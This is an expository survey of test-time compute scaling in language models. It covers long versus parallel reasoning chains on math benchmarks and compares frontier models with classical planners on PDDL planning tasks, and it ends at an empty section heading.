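*Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling* (Tillman, 2026) uses the term "compute extrapolation" for a model's ability to benefit from longer chains than it learned from. Suppose a model's chains reached at most 100,000 tokens in training. If the model has this ability, its accuracy keeps rising as the limit is raised to a million tokens; otherwise, the higher limit gives no better results. The idea also applies to other methods that a model learns in training, such as dividing a task among several agents.

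The longest chain in training is a poor reference point, because a single enormous task would shift it while teaching the model very little. Tillman instead uses N, the amount of computation per task below which 99% of the training computation took place. Two numbers then describe what happens beyond N:

- The **ceiling** is the multiple of N at which performance stops improving. If it improves up to 20 times N and then levels off, the ceiling is 20.
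- The **slope** compares the gains beyond N with those that the earlier trend would predict.

If f is the curve fitted to performance below N, and C is a larger amount of computation, the slope is the number p for which actual performance at C equals

$$f(N) + p\,[f(C) - f(N)].$$

If accuracy rises by 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in computation and reaches 60% at N, the trend predicts 70% at ten times N. The slope is 0.5 if the model actually scores 65%, and zero if it stays at 60%. Tillman expects the slope to fall as C moves further beyond N, but thinks many methods may have no absolute ceiling, or one between a thousand and a million times N.

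The bridge graphs show how a model can fail to extrapolate. Models trained on short chains gained little from a larger token limit, because those that hadn't succeeded early had not learned how to continue. The Path model was an exception in that it occasionally recovered, and self-training made it do so regularly. A general method for detecting failure and starting again should remain useful beyond the lengths seen in training, provided the model can keep track of a very long text.

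The model should also do better if it can tell when it is making progress. Tillman therefore expects higher ceilings in mathematics and computer security, where partial progress is fairly easy to recognise, than in fields where it isn't. Better management of long contexts and larger teams of agents could raise these ceilings further.

Tillman believes that compute extrapolation is recent. In Tillman's view, o1 and R1 stopped benefiting from longer chains at about the lengths they had trained on, and companies began to master the ability only in the year before November 2026, perhaps only in some fields. Outsiders can't easily confirm the timing, since companies rarely publish how much computation each training task used. DeepSeek's account of R1 is unusually open, but the first stage of reinforcement learning and the benchmark tests both capped chains at 32,768 tokens, so the published scores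 don't show what R1 would have done with more tokens.

If Tillman is right, testing a model for dangerous abilities becomes much harder. A model that fails a test when its chains are as long as the longest it trained on might pass with a hundred times as much computation, and few testers could afford that much for every task.

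## Long chains against many chains on mathematical problems

With 32,000 tokens to spend on an AIME problem, a model could write one chain of 32,000 tokens, or sixteen chains of 2,000 followed by a majority vote. Researchers have compared these options many times since 2024 and reached opposite conclusions, partly because the two use equal resources only when measured in tokens.

### What equal cost means

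The usual estimate of 2NT FLOPs for N parameters and T tokens, which Snell, Lee and colleagues use in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024), makes the two options equal. But it leaves out attention to earlier text, whose cost grows with the square of a chain's length. For a standard transformer with L layers of width d, one chain takes about

$$C_{\text{one}} = 2NT + 2LdT^2$$

FLOPs, while k chains of T/k tokens take

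$$C_{k} = 2NT + \frac{2LdT^2}{k}.$$

For a model with 32 billion parameters, 64 layers and a width of 5,120, the single chain of 32,000 tokens takes about 30% more arithmetic than the sixteen short chains. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, 28 layers and a width of 1,536, it takes about 80% more, because attention makes up a larger share of the smaller model's arithmetic.

The difference in waiting time is much larger. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling*, explain that the hardware has to read all the model's parameters from memory to produce each token. When it handles a single request, this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. Having read the parameters, it can compute the next token for sixteen chains in almost the same time as for one. Their main test model, s1.1-32B, wrote 22.7 tokens per second in a single chain.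 At that speed, the two options compare as follows:

| | One chain of 32,000 tokens | Sixteen chains of 2,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| FLOPs | 2.7 × 10¹⁵ | 2.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| Waiting time | about 23 minutes | about 1.5 minutes |

A single chain can use fewer tokens than many parallel chains but take longer to finish. On MATH500, s1.1-32B reached 83.3% accuracy with about 2,500 tokens in one chain. Majority voting needed about 22,000 tokens to reach the same accuracy but finished 1.6 times faster.

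Extra chains add little time only up to a point. With 64 chains, Wang and colleagues found that the wait grew slightly, because the hardware also has to read stored results for the earlier text of every chain. A company that serves many users at once also gains less from running chains in parallel, since other users' requests already fill the spare capacity. Speculative decoding can speed up long chains. A small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass, which made the reasoning model QwQ-32B up to 1.64 times as fast.

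*Kinetics* (2025) counts both memory access and arithmetic for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. On this measure, attention, rather than the number of parameters, accounts for most of the resources used in long generation, and small models lose much of their apparent advantage.

Most providers charge a flat rate for each output token, including hidden reasoning, so a customer usually pays about the same for either option, apart from any charge for sending the prompt sixteen times. Revising an answer in separate calls can add input charges, because each call resends the earlier attempts.

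### Revisions for easy problems, a mixture for hard ones

Snell and colleagues compared revising answers with making fresh attempts on MATH. Prompting alone rarely got models of the time to fix their own mistakes, so the team fine-tuned PaLM 2-S*, a Google model, to revise its answers. Each training example had up to four wrong answers followed by a correct one. They favoured wrong answers that resembled the correct one, so that the model would learn to edit its work rather than start again.

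A series of N revisions narrowly beat N independent attempts, whether a verifier or a vote chose among the answers. The series needed this selection step because the model turned about 38% of its correct answers into wrong ones when revising. In its training data, the earlier answers in a series were always wrong, so it hadn't learned to leave a correct answer alone.

The best mix of sequential revisions and parallel chains depended on a problem's difficulty, which Snell and colleagues measured by how often the model solved it in 2,048 samples. With 128 answers per problem, the model did best on the easiest problems when all the answers formed one series of revisions, and on harder problems when they were split into several shorter series. A first attempt at an easy problem is usually close to right and needs only a correction, whereas a hard problem may need a different approach.

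Choosing the mixture by difficulty beat best-of-n with as little as a quarter of the answers, 64 instead of 256. But this comparison leaves out the 2,048 samples used to estimate each problem's difficulty. A practical system would need an estimate that takes less compute.

The team also asked whether the computation would have been better spent on a larger model. A model M times as large costs M times as much to train and to run. The small model can match that total by multiplying its test-time compute by

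$$M + \frac{3(M-1)}{R},$$

where R is the number of tokens it will generate over its lifetime divided by the number it read in training. For a model 14 times as large, the multiplier is about 258 when R is 0.16, but only about 16 when R is 22. A heavily used small model therefore has little extra computation to spend on each question. Extra test-time compute generally won on easy and medium problems or when R was low, and the larger model won on hard problems or when R was high.

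These experiments revised complete, short solutions. They are only a rough guide to what happens when a reasoning model extends a single chain.

### Forcing a chain to continue

A reasoning model normally writes a special marker when it has finished thinking, then gives its answer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used this marker to control the length of the chain, a method they call budget forcing. To shorten a chain, a program inserts the marker early, and the model has to answer from its reasoning so far. To lengthen one, the program blocks the marker and inserts the word "Wait". In their example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry" and tried to stop, but after "Wait" it counted again and found three.

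s1-32B is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct fine-tuned on 1,000 questions with reasoning chains from a Gemini reasoning model. Forcing it to continue, by blocking its end-of-thinking marker and adding "Wait", raised its score on AIME 2024 from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems out of 30. The gains had levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could trap the model in a loop. On MATH500, adding "Wait" twice left the score at 93.0%.

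A vote over 64 samples from the original Qwen model couldn't match s1-32B, and Muennighoff and colleagues concluded from this that sequential reasoning scales better than parallel sampling. But s1-32B had also been trained on 1,000 chains that the original model hadn't seen, so the comparison mixes the effect of longer chains with the effect of training.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, tested the two parts of budget forcing, shortening chains and extending them, separately. The rise in accuracy with length came mainly from cutting chains short. A lower limit makes the model answer more problems before it has finished working on them, so even ordinary models that write short solutions produce such a curve. The curve shows how much accuracy a model loses when its chains are cut short, not how much it could gain from longer ones.

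Adding "Wait" did much less. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs kept the same answer about 98% of the time, and its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed at 77.8%. Other models switched back and forth between answers. One answered that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the next. A program without access to the right answer can't determine when to stop adding "Wait".

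Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, used the method to force much longer chains from three distilled models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The smallest normally wrote 385 tokens for a GSM8K problem and was right 82.2% of the time. Its accuracy rose to 87.3% when "Wait" stretched the average chain to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at about 16,000 tokens. Dividing 16,000 tokens among independent chains and taking a majority vote instead raised accuracy 10.1 percentage points above the normal setting. Voting was therefore about 22 points more accurate than forced thinking, although the paper's abstract gives the largest gain as 20%.

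The team argues that even the early improvement was an illusion. After each "Wait", they sampled several final answers and measured their entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more. On GSM8K it rose from 0.23 to 2.79 by the time the chains reached about 6,100 tokens. They explain the rise and fall in accuracy with a simple model, in which the answers follow one bell curve and the reward follows another. If the centres are a distance D apart and v is the sum of the two variances, the average reward is

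$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi v}}\,e^{-D^2/2v},$$

which is highest when v = D². A model whose answers cluster in the wrong place therefore does better at first as they spread out, because more of them land near the right one. Beyond that point, too many land far away.

The measured rise in entropy plausibly explains the later decline, but the bell curves don't explain the early gain well. Near misses earn partial credit under the curves, whereas a GSM8K answer that is off by one is wrong. Random variation over whole numbers would seldom produce the right answer, so a gain of five points probably includes some real corrections. Ghosal and colleagues were also forcing the model to write about 40 times as much as it normally would on primary-school arithmetic.

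### Training a model to use a budget

A model can also learn to plan for a given length. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, added an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to each training problem. They then used reinforcement learning with the reward

$$r = \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] - 0.0003\,\lvert n_{\text{target}} - n_{\text{written}}\rvert.$$

A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens over the target length receives a reward of 0.7 instead of 1. After 700 training steps, the average length of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's chains on mathematical problems was within about 3% of the target.

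With 512 or 1,024 tokens, L1 scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the model it was trained from did with budget forcing. Budget forcing often cut a chain off in the middle of a step, while L1 had learned to fit a solution within the limit. L1 still did better with more tokens. On AIME 2025, one version solved 12.3% of the problems with a target of 1,024 tokens and 22.5% with a longer target. In one of the paper's examples, the model set up a problem correctly with 512 tokens but added 104,976 and 186,624 to get 391,600. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, and solved the problem.

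Aggarwal and Welleck found that, with the same number of tokens, majority voting was "almost always worse" than a longer chain, though it could still add more than ten points to a model's score. But their longest target was 3,600 tokens, while the model they started from had been trained with a limit of 24,000. Without L1's limits, that model scored 27.3% on AIME 2025. They therefore compared the methods at lengths where many chains were still too short to finish and extra length should help most.

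### Attempts that run out of room

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the most one-sided result in favor of sequential reasoning. Sharma and Chopra tested five open models on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA, with three, six or nine attempts per question and at most 4,096 tokens per attempt. The parallel attempts were independent, while for each sequential attempt the model received its earlier attempts and a prompt to continue, look for errors and verify its approach. They chose the final answer by a vote over all the attempts, and they recommend giving more weight to attempts in which the model was more certain of its next tokens.

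Successive refinement scored higher than independent attempts in 43 of 45 configurations (95.6%), tied in one and scored lower in one. The largest gap was on AIME 2025, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six successive attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

The limit of 4,096 tokens may explain much of this. A parallel attempt that reaches the limit has to stop, whereas a sequential attempt that reaches it can be continued by the next one. In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that limits below about 16,000 tokens considerably lowered the scores of several reasoning models on AIME. Sharma and Chopra's results are consistent with this explanation. Refinement's average lead was 18.6 percentage points on the two AIME tests but only 4.5 on GPQA, where many questions probably need less written work. On AIME, the lead averaged 32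 points for the two Qwen models and nine for the other three, possibly because the Qwen models reached the limit more often.

If that is the explanation, the experiment mainly shows that a long chain can finish calculations that a short one can't. It is weaker evidence that reviewing a finished answer is better than making a fresh attempt.

The individual scores also call for caution. Each AIME test has 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points. For GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2024 with six attempts, one of the paper's tables lists 66.7% for refinement, while another lists at most 56.7% under any of seven voting rules, which would only tie with parallel sampling. The budgets match only in the maximum number of tokens generated. By the sixth attempt, a sequential model may be reading 20,000 tokens of its earlier work, which the parallel version does not process.

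### Why wrong chains are often long

Zeng and colleagues sampled five solutions per question from R1, several smaller models distilled from it, QwQ and LIMO. They sorted each question's solutions by length. The longest were about twice as long as the shortest, but they were no more accurate overall, and on harder benchmarks they were sometimes less accurate. On questions that a model got right in some attempts and wrong in others, the correct solutions were shorter on average for every model on all four benchmarks, three of which were mathematical.

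It is tempting to conclude that the extra length caused the mistakes. But suppose a model's attempts at one problem fall into two groups:

| How the attempt begins | Share of attempts | Length | Chance of a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a good approach | 60% | 4,000 tokens | 95% |
| With a bad approach, followed by backtracking | 40% | 10,000 tokens | 30% |

Correct chains average about 5,000 tokens and wrong ones about 9,400. The extra tokens are still useful, because they correct 30% of the attempts that began badly. If a 4,000-token limit made every longer attempt fail, accuracy would fall from 69% to 57%.

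Muennighoff and colleagues suggest the same explanation for an odd result of their own. They sampled s1-32B repeatedly until each chain fit within a given length limit. Accuracy was higher with tighter limits, although the tightest took an average of 655 tries per problem. In one question they inspected, the short chain went straight to the right approach, while a longer one backtracked a great deal. Selecting short chains favors those that happened to start well, which is different from making the model think less.

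To measure how chain length affects accuracy, researchers have to vary the length themselves. Comparing attempts at the same problem removes the effect of difficulty, but chance differences in how the attempts begin can still affect both length and accuracy. Comparing different problems is even less informative, because hard problems produce both longer chains and more mistakes.

Zeng and colleagues made the models continue for 40 more rounds on 90 AIME problems, inserting "Wait" or "Alternatively" each time. Accuracy fell steadily for QwQ and the smallest distilled model. It rose at first and then fluctuated for LIMO and the distilled models with 14 and 32 billion parameters. No model turned wrong answers into right ones on more than 10% of the problems. The two larger distilled models kept a wrong answer at least 70% of the time. Forced continuation can therefore lower accuracy, at least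 for weaker models, but it differs from a model extending its chain because it has detected a mistake.

### Stopping too late and giving up too soon

Overthinking means that a model keeps reasoning after it could already have answered. At best, this wastes tokens. Wu found that s1 could still produce correct answers with only a third of its output, because long chains often reach the answer early and then solve the problem again another way. At worst, the model replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. In Zeng and colleagues' experiment, QwQ and the smallest distilled model did this more often than they corrected wrong answers.

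The opposite fault is underthinking, in which a model abandons a good idea before working it out. When a long chain reaches a correct intermediate solution but ends with a wrong conclusion, a 2025 paper cited by Zeng and colleagues attributes the failure to underthinking. In some of the failing chains that *ARBOR* examined, the model had abandoned even a complete correct solution.

A model can produce a long chain with a wrong answer because it kept going after finding the right one or because it dropped a promising idea, so length alone can't distinguish the two faults. Stopping earlier helps in the first case, but in the second the model needs to return to the idea and finish the work. Adding "Wait" may help in neither case, because it prompts the model to reconsider without indicating what was wrong.

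Zeng and colleagues made a modest use of the link between length and errors. Their "shortest majority vote" gives each answer the score

$$s_i = \frac{c_i}{\log \ell_i},$$

where $c_i$ is the number of chains that reached the answer and $\ell_i$ is their average length. Suppose two answers have five votes each, one from chains of 8,000 tokens and the other from chains of 20,000. Their scores are 0.56 and 0.50, so the answer from the shorter chains wins. With a sixth vote, the other answer would score 0.61 and win instead. Length mostly breaks near-ties.

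This matters most with two samples, where an ordinary vote is tied if they disagree. For the 32-billion-parameter distilled model on AIME, the rule raised accuracy from 59.8% to 62.2%. With 16 samples, the largest gain for any of the five models was 2.2 percentage points, and two models did slightly worse.

### Why the contests disagree

The main comparisons differ in how the chain grew and in how the longer option produced its final answer:

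| Contest | What made the chain longer | Final answer of the longer option | Better at equal tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Revisions learned in training | Chosen from all revisions | Revisions, or a mixture on hard problems |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | A length target learned in training | The only answer | Longer chain |
| Sharma and Chopra | A prompt to continue after each attempt | Vote over all attempts | Refinement |
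| Wang and colleagues, s1.1-32B | Budget forcing, up to 8,192 tokens | The only answer | Longer chain |
| Zeng and colleagues | Up to 40 forced revisions | The last answer | Independent chains |
| Ghosal and colleagues | "Wait", up to about 16,000 tokens | The last answer | Independent chains |

Much of the disagreement depends on whether the chains had finished. Aggarwal and Welleck tested target lengths well below the length their starting model had trained for, and Sharma and Chopra's limit probably cut many attempts short. Longer chains did better in both cases. Zeng and colleagues and Ghosal and colleagues forced models to continue chains they had chosen to end, and independent chains did better. After their graph experiments, Mirtaheri and colleagues similarly advised lengthening chains until they are long enough to be useful and then sampling more of them.

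In *Scaling over Scaling* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 53.3% on AIME 2024 with 32 parallel samples and 30.0% with sequential scaling on the same budget. The sequential score was no higher than the model's starting score, so the additional rounds apparently did not help.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) is harder to reconcile with the other findings. It tested reasoning models that skipped their long chains and wrote many solutions directly. Choosing among these solutions gave better results than one full chain of thought, with a much shorter wait. Some problems evidently don't need the long chain if the system can try enough short solutions and has a reasonable way to choose among them. However, the comparison was based on waiting time, which inherently favours parallel work.

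The first few hundred tokens of reasoning can also improve accuracy far more than the next few thousand. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) provides an example outside mathematics. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-5 scored 20.1% with no reasoning tokens and 41.4% with an average of 477. The paper still concludes that further scaling is not yet effective on such tasks. Two studies can therefore correctly reach different conclusions about whether more thinking helps if one starts from no reasoning and the other from a full chain.

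The method of selecting an answer also affects the comparison. Zeng et al. and Ghosal et al. used a vote to choose among the independent chains' answers but took only the last answer from the long chain. They therefore gave no credit for a correct answer that the model reached partway through and then abandoned. Snell et al. avoided this by choosing among all the revisions. Without that step, their model would have discarded many correct answers.

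Selection can't fully explain parallel sampling's lead, however. Zeng and colleagues also measured coverage, which counts a problem as solved if any answer is correct, including those a chain gave along the way. Ten independent samples still covered more AIME problems than 40 rounds of revision with the same number of tokens, presumably because a model that revises its own work tends to stay close to its first idea.

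### What carries over to newer models

These comparisons used models from 2025 or earlier, many of them with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The compute calculations still apply to any standard transformer, and so does the warning against treating the link between length and errors as causal. The results for forced thinking are less likely to apply to current models, because users usually choose an effort setting, which resembles L1's trained length targets more than a program that keeps inserting "Wait".

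The 2026 tests by Hariri and colleagues give some idea of what such settings do, although the model they tested, gpt-oss-20b, dates from 2025. On their competition problems, a perfect judge choosing among 80 low-effort chains would have scored lower than an imperfect verifier did with 80 medium-effort chains. Going from medium to high effort raised coverage by less than two points. Higher effort uses more tokens, so the comparisons aren't at equal token counts, but the results fit the idea that length matters most until chains have room to finish.

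Most published comparisons of frontier models concern waiting time. Meta found that parallel agents beat one agent that thinks for longer. This agrees with the measurements by Wang and colleagues, in which voting did better when methods were compared by time, even where it did worse when they were compared by tokens. Meta's finding does not show which method would do better on hard mathematics if both used the same number of tokens.

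The answer may also have changed since 2025. If Tillman is right that compute extrapolation is recent, the early plateaus and declines may have occurred because the models had never learned to use the extra tokens.

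## Planning tasks and classical search

The studies of mathematical problems compare different ways of using a language model. Planning tasks also let researchers compare language models with conventional programs, which have searched for plans since long before language models existed.

A planning task consists of a starting state, a goal and a list of possible actions. Suppose a truck and a package are both in Paris, and the package has to reach London. Roads join Paris to Lille and Lille to London. The actions are loading, driving and unloading, and each has preconditions and effects. Driving from Paris to Lille requires the truck to be in Paris, and its effect is that the truck is in Lille and no longer in Paris. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. Here it has four steps: load the package, drive to Lille, drive to London and unload the package.

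Researchers usually write such tasks in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language. One file describes the domain, such as deliveries by truck, and another describes the particular task. A program can then check any proposed plan exactly, one action at a time.

This task has only 12 states, because the truck can be in three places and the package in four (any of the three cities or the truck). With five trucks, ten packages and twenty cities, there are about 3 × 10²⁰ states.

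### How a planner searches

A classical planner searches such a space with a heuristic, code that estimates how far a state is from the goal. The heuristic does the same job as the value model in a tree search, but usually without any machine learning. In greedy best-first search, the planner keeps a list of the states it has found. It takes the state with the lowest estimate, works out every state one action away, adds those to the list with their estimates, and repeats until it reaches the goal. If a promising path fails, the planner continues from the next-best state on the list.

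One of the best-known heuristics, called FF, solves an easier version of the task in which actions never undo anything. A truck that drives from Paris to Lille then counts as being in both cities. The number of steps in this easier plan is the estimate. At the start of the delivery task, the planner has two options:

| First action | Remaining steps in the easier version | Estimate | True distance |
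|---|---|---|---|
| Load the package | Drive to Lille, drive to London, unload | 3 | 3 |
| Drive to Lille without it | Drive to Paris, load, drive to London, unload | 4 | 5 |

The second estimate is too low because the truck still counts as being in Lille after it returns to Paris. But the heuristic ranks the options correctly, so the planner loads the package first.

*LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning* (Gestrin and Seipp, 2026) compared many heuristics in the same search program on 720 competition tasks. Blind search, which has no useful estimate, solved 116 tasks and ran out of memory on 550. The FF heuristic solved 350, and the best hand-made heuristic solved 352. Even a very crude heuristic that only counts unmet goals solved 334, nearly three times as many as blind search. All of these methods search, but only blind search comes close to brute force.

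### PlanBench and o1

For several years, language models did badly at planning. PlanBench, a set of tests from 2022, includes 600 Blocksworld tasks with three to five blocks and plans of at most 16 steps. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, reported that the best ordinary language model solved 62.6% of them. When they disguised the same tasks by renaming things, no ordinary model reached 5%. Telling GPT-4 how to translate the disguised names back raised its score only to 10%.

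OpenAI's o1-preview did much better, but not consistently:

| Blocksworld tasks | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Original 600 tasks | 97.8% |
| Disguised names | 52.8% |
| Names replaced with random strings | 37.3% |
| 110 larger tasks, with plans of 20 to 40 steps | 23.6% |

The model also had trouble recognising tasks that had no solution. It identified 27 of 100 such tasks and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 tasks in each of the first three sets, at about a quarter of a second per task. o1-preview took 40 seconds per task on the original tasks and 111 on those with random names. This early version of o1 seemed to have a cap on its reasoning tokens, which may have lowered its scores on long plans.

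### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published the best-known negative result, *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. Ordinary models matched or beat the reasoning models on small puzzles but did worse on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left.

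Most of the argument was about two of the puzzles, the Towers of Hanoi and River Crossing. The Towers of Hanoi takes at least 2ᴺ − 1 moves with N disks. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) replied that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so Apple had marked models wrong for not solving unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen argued that models had learned the method for the Towers of Hanoi but stopped because the list of moves was too long. When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the moves for 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

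The objection about River Crossing is correct, and Apple's revised paper keeps only puzzles with fewer than six pairs. The objection about output length is weaker. By Lawsen's estimate of ten tokens per move, Tower of Hanoi with eight disks needs about 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen concluded that the models were cutting their answers short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first wrong move with eight disks typically came at around move 40 of 255. The models also failed at River Crossing with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

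In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the length problem by having Gemini 2.5 Pro produce only a few moves at a time from the current position. The model still began to fail at about eight disks. Two copies of the model working in dialogue did worse, often moving disks back and forth without making progress.

The same researchers got a very different result on River Crossing when they used only solvable puzzles. Gemini reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With a boat for four, two pairs can cross together and one pair can bring the boat back. After 98 of these round trips, the last two pairs cross, so the plan is long but takes almost no search. With five pairs and a boat for three, there is no such routine, and few sequences of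 crossings solve the puzzle.

The Towers of Hanoi needs no search either, since a simple rule determines every move. Failing at it therefore shows unreliable execution more than poor planning. A model that gets 99% of its moves right would complete all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle only 8% of the time. This explanation fits Apple's finding that models did no better when the prompt included the algorithm. It also fits the million-move run described earlier, which succeeded by voting on every move.

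### Search by prompt

*Inference-Time Computations for LLM Reasoning and Planning* (Parashar, Olson and colleagues, 2025) compared single reasoning chains, voting and two kinds of tree search on eleven datasets. No method was consistently best.

Xia, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Unsolvable*, got larger gains from search inside the chain. One of their tests was trip planning, where the model has to arrange stays in several cities using only direct flights. They used 100 tasks at the hardest level and gave the model either examples with solutions only or examples that wrote out a depth-first search. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's results were:

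| Method | Examples with solutions only | Examples with a written search |
|---|---|---|
| One answer without thinking mode | 0% | 3% |
| Best of three answers | 0% | 9% |
| Repeated revision | 0% | 7% |
| Thinking mode | 4% | 40% |

Neither the examples nor thinking mode helped much alone. The model apparently needed both a search method to follow and enough room to carry it out. Three answers is a very small sample, though. Thinking mode also probably used far more tokens, so the test doesn't compare the methods on an equal token budget.

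### Language models against competition winners

Models have since caught up with planners on one demanding test. For *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025, revised 2026), Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks are much larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld and some plans of more than a thousand steps. Each model got one attempt per task, with no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task.

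Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 tasks. The best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, solved 234, and DecStar, another winner at the 2023 competition, solved 227. GPT-5 solved 205, and LAMA, an older planner that researchers often use as a baseline, solved 204. GPT-3.5 had solved none and GPT-4.1 only 20.

The researchers then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. This makes no difference to a planner, but a model can no longer use what it knows about trucks or elevators. Each domain has 45 tasks:

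| Domain | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini, scrambled names | GPT-5 | GPT-5, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 29 | 34 | 31 | 21 | 12 |
| Childsnack (serving sandwiches to children, some with allergies) | 23 | 44 | 40 | 38 | 33 |
| Floortile (robots painting a pattern) | 21 | 25 | 18 | 10 | 3 |
| Miconic (running an elevator) | 45 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 28 |
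| Rovers (collecting samples and sending data) | 31 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 10 |
| Sokoban (pushing boxes through a maze) | 22 | 15 | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts) | 30 | 45 | 44 | 45 | 38 |
| Transport (delivering packages) | 33 | 30 | 34 | 27 | 21 |
| **Total** | **234** | **245** | **231** | **205** | **152** |

Gemini solved only 14 fewer tasks when the names were scrambled, while GPT-5 solved 53 fewer and DeepSeek-R1 solved 64 fewer, falling from 157 to 93. Recognising familiar domains can't be the main reason for Gemini's high score. Its chains of thought show that it often recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure alone, so it could still draw on what it had learned about them in training. But it never recognised the other four domains, and its net loss was seven tasks in each group. Gemini also wrote much longer chains for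 the scrambled tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 reasoning tokens, so it may have failed a few tasks because it ran out of tokens.

Gemini's lead of 11 tasks over Scorpion Maidu is small, and with one attempt per task, some of it could be luck. The three planners also have different strengths, and taking the best one in each domain would give 253 solved tasks, more than Gemini's total. The safer conclusion is that the best model and the best planners performed about equally well, which is still a very large change from two years earlier.

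### Where models win and where planners win

Scores differed much more in individual domains than in total. Gemini beat Scorpion Maidu by 45 to 30 in Spanner, but lost by 16 to 31 in Rovers and 15 to 22 in Sokoban. A plausible explanation is that models do best where one simple rule solves every task in the domain, but Corrêa and colleagues did not test this.

Spanner has such a rule. A worker walks down a one-way corridor towards a gate, passing spanners that can each tighten only one nut. The worker will succeed by picking up every spanner along the way, but many heuristics make this rule hard to find. In FF's easier version of the task, nothing gets used up, so one spanner can tighten all the nuts and a second is unnecessary. A search guided by this version may leave spanners behind, and the mistake becomes apparent only when the worker can't go back for them.

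An earlier study by the same team, *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (2025), shows how badly this misleads planners. Six standard heuristics each solved 30 of 90 Spanner tasks, no more than blind search. Some planners perform better, and DecStar solved 38 of the 45 Spanner tasks in the newer test.

Blocksworld also has an easy method, which is to put every block on the table and then build the required stacks. Gemini often used it. Sokoban has no such simple method. The player can push boxes but not pull them, so a single push into a corner may make the puzzle unsolvable. A good player has to look ahead, which gives the advantage to a fast program with a long list of states.

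Simple rules can't fully explain the results. In Miconic, an elevator can pick up and deliver passengers one at a time, yet Gemini solved only 36 of the 45 tasks, while all three planners solved every one. Plans in that domain can exceed 1,400 steps, so execution errors probably matter there, as they did in the Towers of Hanoi. Rovers may combine long plans with a lot to keep track of, since its tasks have up to 29 vehicles.

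*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers some indirect support. Huang, Zhang and colleagues analysed how open models of up to 27 billion parameters answered 1,040 questions about planning, and found that the results fitted two separate abilities. One was judging what a single action requires and changes. The other was judging which states are reachable at all and which facts must become true in any successful plan. The first ability improved with larger models and longer chains, but the second hardly changed. Eight models could use files to record visited states and dead ends, and seven of them were no more accurate overall with the files. Sokoban depends heavily on the second ability, but these models are much weaker than Gemini 3.1 Pro, which may not have the same limit.

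### Computation and shortest plans

Although the scores were equal, Corrêa and colleagues estimate that the language models used orders of magnitude more energy and time than the planners. Each planner ran on a single processor core with 8 GiB of memory and typically solved a task within seconds, while DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. A company that already has its delivery problem in PDDL therefore has little reason to use a language model as the planner.

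Classical planners also remain clearly ahead of language models when the plan has to be the shortest possible. To show that a ten-step plan is the shortest, a planner has to rule out every plan of nine steps or fewer. The A* algorithm can do this without listing them all. It ranks each state by the number of steps taken so far plus the estimated number remaining. If the estimate is never too high, any plan A* returns is guaranteed to be a shortest one. A language model may find a short plan, but its chain of thought doesn't guarantee that no shorter plan exists.

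### Models that write for a planner

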